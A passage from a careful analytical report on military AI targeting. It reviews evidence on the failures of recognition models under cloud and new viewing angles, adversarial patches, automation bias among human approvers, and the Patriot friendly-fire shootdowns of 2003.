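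Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial scenes, adding simulated cloud at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84 per cent on clear pictures, 34 per cent at the third level and 15 per cent at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole picture. People would struggle with those pictures too, but a calibrated model's confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy. Nearly all of these models became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 4 percentage points on clear pictures. At the fifth level it ranged from 32 to 82 points, depending on the model.

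Temperature scaling did not solve this, because Lehmann and colleagues had set the divisor on clear pictures, as an army would probably have to. A more elaborate method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. Letting the models refer their least confident answers to a person did not help either, because under the heaviest cloud their confidence was so high that they referred hardly any. The ranking of the models also changed, so knowing which was best calibrated in clear weather was almost no help in predicting which would be best under cloud. The cloud was simulated and the models were labelling whole scenes, not vehicles, so the exact figures would differ for a weapon. Still, a rule such as "fire only above 95 per cent confidence" is clearly unsafe if nobody has checked that the confidence scores are accurate in the weather where the weapon will be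 used.

### New places and new angles

Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar pictures have their own form of distribution shift. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a public collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle models taken with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed picture of the ground. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the same types of vehicle at a factory, in a town and in woodland. To find out what the network relied on, Shaya also trained one version on images with the vehicles blanked out and another on images with everything else blanked out.

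| What the network could see | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In familiar scenes, the network could identify the vehicle three times out of four without seeing it, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing, because something in the surrounding ground indicated which vehicle it was. In new scenes the same clue misled it, and hiding the background raised accuracy by 8 points. That is only a small part of the 74-point fall, so the background cannot fully explain it.

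In MSTAR, the best-known public test of military vehicle recognition, the background also helps to identify the vehicle. The test uses radar images of ten military vehicles, which American defence agencies released in the 1990s. Networks score about 99 per cent on it, but Shaya's network still scored 73.3 per cent when given only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each image. A 99 per cent score on MSTAR therefore gives a buyer little reason to expect good results elsewhere.

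The radar's downward viewing angle matters almost as much as the scene. Shaya kept the number of training pictures fixed and varied only their angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle produce the strongest echoes.

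These numbers do not measure the error rate of any real weapon. Telling 40 vehicle models apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and the test counts mistaking one van for another as an error. Armed forces also have classified data, which may cover far more places and angles than the public collections. The drop in score is more informative than the final score, because the network was the same and only the scene or the angle had changed.

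Some changes cause much less trouble. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection of 40 vehicles, found that newer networks performed very well when the radar's frequency band or polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) changed. But training on more radar data does not always solve the problem. Shaya also tried a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes.

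### Too few pictures of the right vehicles

An army cannot photograph an enemy's missile launchers from every angle and in every season, so developers often train target-recognition models on synthetic pictures, rendered from 3D models or generated with AI. Models trained this way tend to do worse on real pictures. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the synthetic-to-real gap.

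Some of the same researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured the gap for 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard tank and the M109 howitzer. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 8 or 24 real photographs of each type, with and without synthetic pictures, and tested it on 449 other real photographs. The scores below are out of 100 and rise as the detector finds more vehicles, labels them correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

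| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D renderings and AI-generated pictures that follow the outlines of 3D models | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The detector scored 26.6 when trained on renderings alone. But when both kinds of synthetic picture were added, it did about as well with eight photographs of each vehicle as it did with 24 photographs and no synthetic pictures. This is good evidence that recognition of rare military equipment is improving, at least in easy conditions. The photographs came from the web and mostly showed vehicles close up, and Fokkinga and colleagues note that small or distant vehicles would be harder to find.

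Tests on radar images gave a similar result. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained networks to recognise ten types of target (*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, 2025). A network trained only on synthetic images identified 43 per cent of real targets correctly. Adding 250 real images raised this to 86 per cent, and averaging the outputs of 25 such networks raised it to 92 per cent. Averaging 25 networks trained only on synthetic images lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, because they had all been trained on the same unrealistic images.

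### Vehicles that are not on the list

Accuracy on known targets does not measure a more dangerous error, which is mistaking an unfamiliar object for a target. A war zone contains many things that a model has never seen, and a weapon should not attack a new type of crane because it resembles a launcher more than anything else on the list. Flynn and colleagues therefore included vehicles absent from the training data, which the system was supposed to reject. With these included, the accuracy of a single network trained with the 250 real images fell from 86 to 71 per cent, and combining 25 networks raised it only to between 74 and 76 per cent. The system mistook many of the unknown vehicles for two particular types of target, which was a large source of error.

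Gaps in a library of known vehicles can have a similar effect. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 of the 40 vehicle models had training pictures at the angle used in the test, while the other ten had pictures only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when none of the 40 had training pictures at the test angle. Adding pictures at that angle for most of the vehicles therefore made the network worse at identifying the rest. It misidentified nearly 90 per cent of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30 better-covered vehicles.

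Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, which slightly overstates the data, because the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, and the network could not answer "unknown". But Shaya's proposed remedy does not depend on confidence. The sensor's angle is always known, so software can check whether the library has pictures of each candidate vehicle from a similar angle, and pass the image to an analyst if it does not.

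Researchers are also developing better methods for rejecting unfamiliar objects. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested an additional check on photographs of unfamiliar aircraft and birds that an ordinary confidence check had accepted with high confidence. The additional check rejected 375 of the 388 aircraft but only 189 of the 281 birds. A method that works on one kind of object evidently needs separate testing on others.

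### Deliberate deception

Enemies, unlike weather, may deliberately try to fool a sensor. Researchers have mostly tested this with printed patterns designed to confuse a particular detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put large printed sheets on or around a car and photographed it from above. With a sheet on the roof, the detector's score for whether an object was present fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score about 0.2 or 0.3, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, an old one called YOLOv3, but a real opponent might not.

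In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), the targets were uncrewed boats with a printed pattern on the hull. The attacker had full knowledge of two detectors, which missed 6 of 33 boats and 8 of 35 respectively, all in images where they had found the boat without the pattern. With so few images, the first detector's true miss rate could be anywhere from about one in twelve to one in three. A detector of a different design, which the attacker had not prepared for, missed only 5 to 8 per cent. Glare and spray made the pattern up to 22 percentage points more effective. None of the patterns made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

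Both experiments were about hiding vehicles from a detector. A weapon does not attack a vehicle it fails to detect, so hiding mainly harms the side using the detector. Neither experiment measured the deception that would cause mistaken engagements, which is making something harmless look like a target.

Public evidence on ordinary camouflage is also thin, because pictures are scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) had a set of 15 military vehicles but found photographs of only seven of them under foliage or netting. Most were close-ups from ground level that still showed the vehicle plainly. A fixed set of photographs also cannot show how an enemy would change its camouflage over weeks of fighting as it learned what worked.

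### What armed forces have reported

The most quoted result from a military test dates from 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target-recognition program. Developers had trained it on data from a sensor showing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor showing several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but according to Simpson "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

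Simpson gave only rough figures, and the account does not include the number of images, so this is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. But it is consistent with the later experiments. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles had all changed, and Shaya found that a network can lose most of its accuracy when only the angle changes.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in satellite and drone images with AI. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a base in North Carolina in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's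 rate was about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow.

Those percentages leave out false alarms, so they do not show how many harmless vehicles the software would endanger. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out speed, which is a major reason for using the software.

The figures are also old. Maven's models have very probably improved since, as the laboratory results suggest, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published comparable numbers. Air Force Times was still citing both the Maven figures and Simpson's in 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system's vision models label possible targets in live video, and people still validate the labels.

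Newer trials have produced more anecdotes than statistics. In a 2025 live-fire test for the US Army, Anduril's Lattice software helped shoot down drones with a perfect record, according to a headline in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). In July 2026 the company reported in a press release, reprinted in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), that its sensors had repeatedly tracked an underwater drone during a multinational demonstration. These are real successes, but neither account gives the number of attempts or indicates whether the system also had to ignore harmless craft.

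Software that identifies a target correctly can still plan a bad attack. In a 2025 US Air Force trial, AI software drew up attack plans faster than people could, but some contained subtle errors, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A general involved gave the example of a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target its sensor could not detect in cloudy weather, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

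Military trials also rarely include an enemy who adapts. The army corps that tested Maven began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. This is a sensible way to develop a system, and it tests the whole chain from sensor to gun, which no laboratory experiment does. But practice targets don't react to the sound of a drone as an enemy might, for example by moving under a bridge.

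### Drone boats and aircraft that failed in tests

Several failures that became public in 2025 had little to do with target recognition. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another rammed the stalled boat, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

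A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it stood by its product's safety.

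The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that Anduril had similar trouble in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice when boats rejected their instructions and stopped, according to an extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that stopped at more than a dozen. Crews spent the night towing boats to shore. Navy personnel complained in a follow-up report that Anduril representatives had misguided them, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

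These boats failed in different ways, and the difference matters for an armed system. Stopping when the instructions make no sense is usually the safer failure, even if the boat becomes a hazard to others nearby. The BlackSea boat that accelerated under tow is more worrying because it did something forceful that nobody had ordered, much as a weapon does in an unintended discharge. Better target recognition would not have prevented either failure. The remedy is to fix the links between one company's software and another's hardware, which engineers can test only after combining the two.

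In November 2025, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests, Reuters reported. On the same day, the company received a $50 million contract for testing, training and support of the drones, according to DroneXL (2025). An Anduril spokesperson called the failures that Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Some failures are expected in equipment still in development, since tests are meant to find faults. But hundreds of tests would support a claim about reliability only if the company also published how many had failed and under what conditions.

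## Experiments on people who supervise weapons

Armed forces usually respond to the failures of target-recognition software by putting a person between the software and the weapon. Researchers test this safeguard by giving people bad advice from a machine and counting how often they follow it.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

An approver must authorize each attack, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". A supervisor with a veto ("on the loop") watches a weapon that will attack unless somebody stops it, like the sailor beside a ship's gun in automatic mode. The attack goes ahead if this supervisor is distracted, whereas a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire if the approver is confused or distracted.

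| | With ten seconds | With ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | Compare the label with the picture and look for obvious problems, such as children in the yard. | Replay the video, use another sensor, call a patrol, check the map of protected sites and ask a lawyer. |
| Supervisor with a veto | Notice that a strike is coming and press stop, if the link works. | Make the same checks as an approver, but only if the weapon gives ten minutes' warning of each strike. |

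An approver who receives 60 recommendations in ten minutes is back to ten seconds for each.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, affects approvers and supervisors differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. An approver makes an error of commission by accepting the label "launcher" on a farmer's truck, while a supervisor makes an error of omission by letting the weapon strike the truck because no alarm appeared.

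The main experiments on targeting advice have tested whether people follow wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about whether people veto a machine's mistakes. Cars provide some indirect evidence, because a driver using Tesla's Autopilot also watches a machine that is usually right. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that the design did not keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts and other controls, and four months later the regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

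### People who followed a random machine

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of automation bias from a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

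| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot. It had told them it was fallible, and they had read in the instructions that mistakes could kill children. Giving the robot a human appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their answers in 65 per cent of disagreements even when the robot was a plain machine that communicated through a text box.

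Still, it made some sense for them to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their answers, they never found out who had been right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The only sign that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed with them, and that was a weak sign. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a perfect partner in about three rounds out of 12, and this robot disagreed in six. The experiments are better evidence of how much damage a bad machine can do when nobody can check it than of people ignoring what they can see.

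Participants were also less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which offers some protection against the worst mistake.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task they could check for themselves, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

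Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft by its wings and tail, then received advice and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and views of AI.

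Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure looks inflated. The percentages for cadets are out of 516 rounds. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so there should have been about 519 easy rounds with advice. The 516 therefore seem to include nearly all of these, even those where the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. Since "following" advice meant switching to it, a cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer would count as having rejected good advice.

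The result on wrong advice is more convincing, but it does not prove that military training was the cause. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became far more familiar in between. Fewer than half the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets who did were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent accuracy in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing.

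### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

The largest experiment with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was especially clear when many civilians might be harmed, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

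This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But comparing sources does not show whether either group approved the right strikes. People could trust software less than they trust officers and still approve too many of its recommendations. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers control a simulated gun while watching 20-second clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The rules allowed the trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried correct AI-style labels, some wrong ones and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference, so the study gave no clear evidence that the trainees deferred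 to the software or benefited from it. With so few participants, though, it could have missed a moderate effect.

The trainees clearly needed help in one of the two scenes, where the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, the trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when it was a rifle but only 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, even in the sharper video, so they shot most of the people with cameras. In the other scene, where the stranger carried a gun or a phone, they chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

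Advice can also change moral judgements, which matters for proportionality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed it again. No group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the robot and human advisers had about the same influence, so replacing the robot with a human would not have made the cadets' judgements more stable.

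Experiments with more senior officers are rarer. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about which features of an AI system would make them trust it for strategic decisions. Their answers might not match how they would behave with a recommendation on the screen.

### Remedies that have been tried

Warning people that the machine could be wrong did not prevent the reversals in Holbrook's experiments. The Australian trainees had a similar warning and may have overreacted, since they seem to have disregarded correct labels along with wrong ones. A useful warning would also have to include guidance on when to doubt the machine.

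Telling people how well tested an adviser is comes closer to that. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The civilians' rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. The cadets' response shows that they read such labels and that a misleading one would influence them. A live confidence score has the same weakness if it stays high when cloud covers the target, as it did in the laboratory tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

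Many designers recommend asking for a human judgement before showing the machine's. Holbrook's participants gave their own judgement first and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. The evidence they cite for these measures comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals, so they may not work in a targeting cell.

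More time helps only if people can use it to get new information. Holbrook's participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone. An officer with no other sensor or patrol to consult is in much the same position.

Explanations have mixed results. More detail removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also found that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves.

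Training people on a machine's failures is promising, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive it. West Point's results are consistent with a benefit from some kind of training. An army could test the idea by showing half of a class examples of the software's mistakes and then giving everyone the same mix of good and bad advice.

### How far the results apply to war

Nobody died because of these choices, and it is unclear how real stakes would change them. The Israeli participants became more cautious about the software when more civilians were at risk, but Holbrook and colleagues suspect that stress would make people trust machines more. Accident investigations, such as those into the Patriot missile crews of 2003, are better evidence on that point.

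The advice was also wrong far more often than any army would accept; Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than a coin toss. Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow a system's mistakes when it is usually right. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make fewer mistakes while its operators miss a larger share of them.

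Military exercises could provide more realistic numbers. In a four-day US Air Force exercise in 2025, AI software gave targeting teams real-time recommendations during a simulated battle, according to Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025). If organisers secretly inserted known errors into such an exercise, they could measure how many the teams caught.

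### Whether a human in the loop secures compliance

The experiments do not support the general claim, often made by defenders of targeting software, that it satisfies the law because a person approves every strike. Someone who glances at the software's label and clicks "yes" has done very little of the verification that Article 57 requires. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, mental limits and opaque software can sideline people who formally keep authority over the use of force. Orders can have the same effect. If an army instructs staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even officers with no automation bias will approve bad strikes.

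Supporters can reply that people without AI also misidentify targets. Holbrook's participants were wrong 28 to 35 per cent of the time before the robot spoke, and the Australian trainees shot people holding cameras in clips with no labels. *Above the law* (2023), an article on how people interpret drone video, opens with an American strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten people. The Pentagon later admitted the strike was a mistake.

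The reply is sound, so deference is a fault only if the machine is bad. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time changes their answer in 58 per cent of disagreements, as in Holbrook's laboratory, and that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's. This person would be right about 82 per cent of the time with a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, but only about 59 per cent of the time with a machine that is right half the time. Deferring to the better machine improves on the person's own 72 per cent, and deferring to it more often would improve the result further.

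But accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so it does not reflect one advantage of human approval. A person who can only accept or reject the software's proposals cannot cause a strike that the same software would not have made alone. Even a mediocre approver will therefore prevent some mistaken strikes, but will also reject some real targets. The advantage disappears if commanders lower the software's threshold for proposing a strike because they expect a person to catch the extra errors.

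Greater accuracy would not remove the need for legal judgements, which in the ICRC's view technical indicators can never replace. Those judgements take time, and software that finds targets quickly leaves less time for each one. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. One officer reviewing all fifty in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Even if every approval were correct, the army could do far more damage, because IHL permits attacks on lawful targets and in the past armies often lacked the capacity to attack them all.

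## Investigations of air-defence accidents

The best-documented cases of automated weapons attacking the wrong thing come from air defence, and they did not involve machine learning. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, and Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, have mostly classified radar contacts by rules that engineers wrote. A rule might label anything that descends towards the radar at certain speeds as a missile. After an accident, investigators can find the rule that failed, which they cannot do with a neural network. The error rates of these older systems also do not show how often a modern classifier would make mistakes.

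The crews' situation is much more relevant to military AI. A Patriot operator sees a label on a screen and has little time to check it, like an officer reviewing an AI system's suggestions. Friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, and systems from different makers have to exchange data without losing any of it. These conditions don't depend on how the software chooses its label. Accident investigations also have an advantage over experiments on operators because these crews believed they were under attack.

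Most of the victims in these accidents were on the same side as the shooters. Shooting down a friendly pilot by mistake does not breach the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. But the same mistake can kill civilians, as it did when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes the British accident summary at length.

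The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The summary records that they sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed.

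The British investigators thought the criteria were much too broad, because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. A working IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The investigators thought the Tornado most likely did not reply because its IFF equipment had lost power, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

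Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to identify false alarms.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, disputed part of this account. He told The Register that a careful reading of the summary showed the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, there is no recorded proof that the crew queried the aircraft properly, and the Tornado's IFF may have been working. Postol also asked how software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The broad criteria may partly explain the error, but the summary does not settle the question.

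### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a check before any Patriot fired, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns for the Army. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

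On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries below: "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, which picked up a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

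This shootdown has features of both kinds of accidental firing. The director did not mean to launch anything, which makes it an unintended discharge, but the system had also misidentified a target, as in a mistaken engagement. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

In an earlier report, Hawley wrote instead that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters because an IFF reply from the jet could have corrected a wrong label on its own track but might have had no effect on a false track nearby.

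An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the evidence looked clear only afterwards and the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriots launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile can arrive before a battery gets permission to fire. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, which Hawley attributes to luck.

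### Three shortfalls and the 18 per cent

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were assigned to protect, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The board also identified three shortfalls in relation to the friendly-fire incidents.

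The board found three problems with Patriot's performance in Iraq. The first was identification friend or foe (IFF), which "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft lacked a common picture of the sky. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust it. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine ballistic missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

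That ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile makes a faulty IFF system especially dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer a query and that enemy missiles never answer. There would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, so a silent track would be friendly about 98 per cent of the time. If only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 failed to answer, a silent track would be friendly about 29 per cent of the time. Patriot also checked flight paths, which would rule out nearly all the silent aircraft as missiles, but the Tornado's descent happened to match a missile's profile.

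*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the most quoted statistic about these accidents, that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were fratricides, meaning attacks on its own side. This is based on 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, and the percentage would be very different with another denominator.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
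| --- | --- | --- |
| When a US Patriot unit fired, how often was the target friendly? | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| How often did a coalition flight end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |

Both figures are correct. An engineer might quote the second as proof of safety, but the first is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm. The 18 per cent is very imprecise, though, because it comes from only 11 engagements. A true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent would be consistent with it.

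The number of shootdowns also understates the number of false alarms. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, described screens showing ballistic missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Once, a technician from the manufacturer ran into the command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after a radar-lock warning, mistaking it for an enemy battery.

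Hawley traces the crews' trust in the Patriot system to decisions made years earlier. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. Operational tests later showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the fault nor explained it to operators. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced crews' training and put less experienced people in key positions. The official inquiry concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

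Hawley had set out much of this explanation before the accidents, in an unpublished 1992 paper, so it did not rest only on hindsight. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

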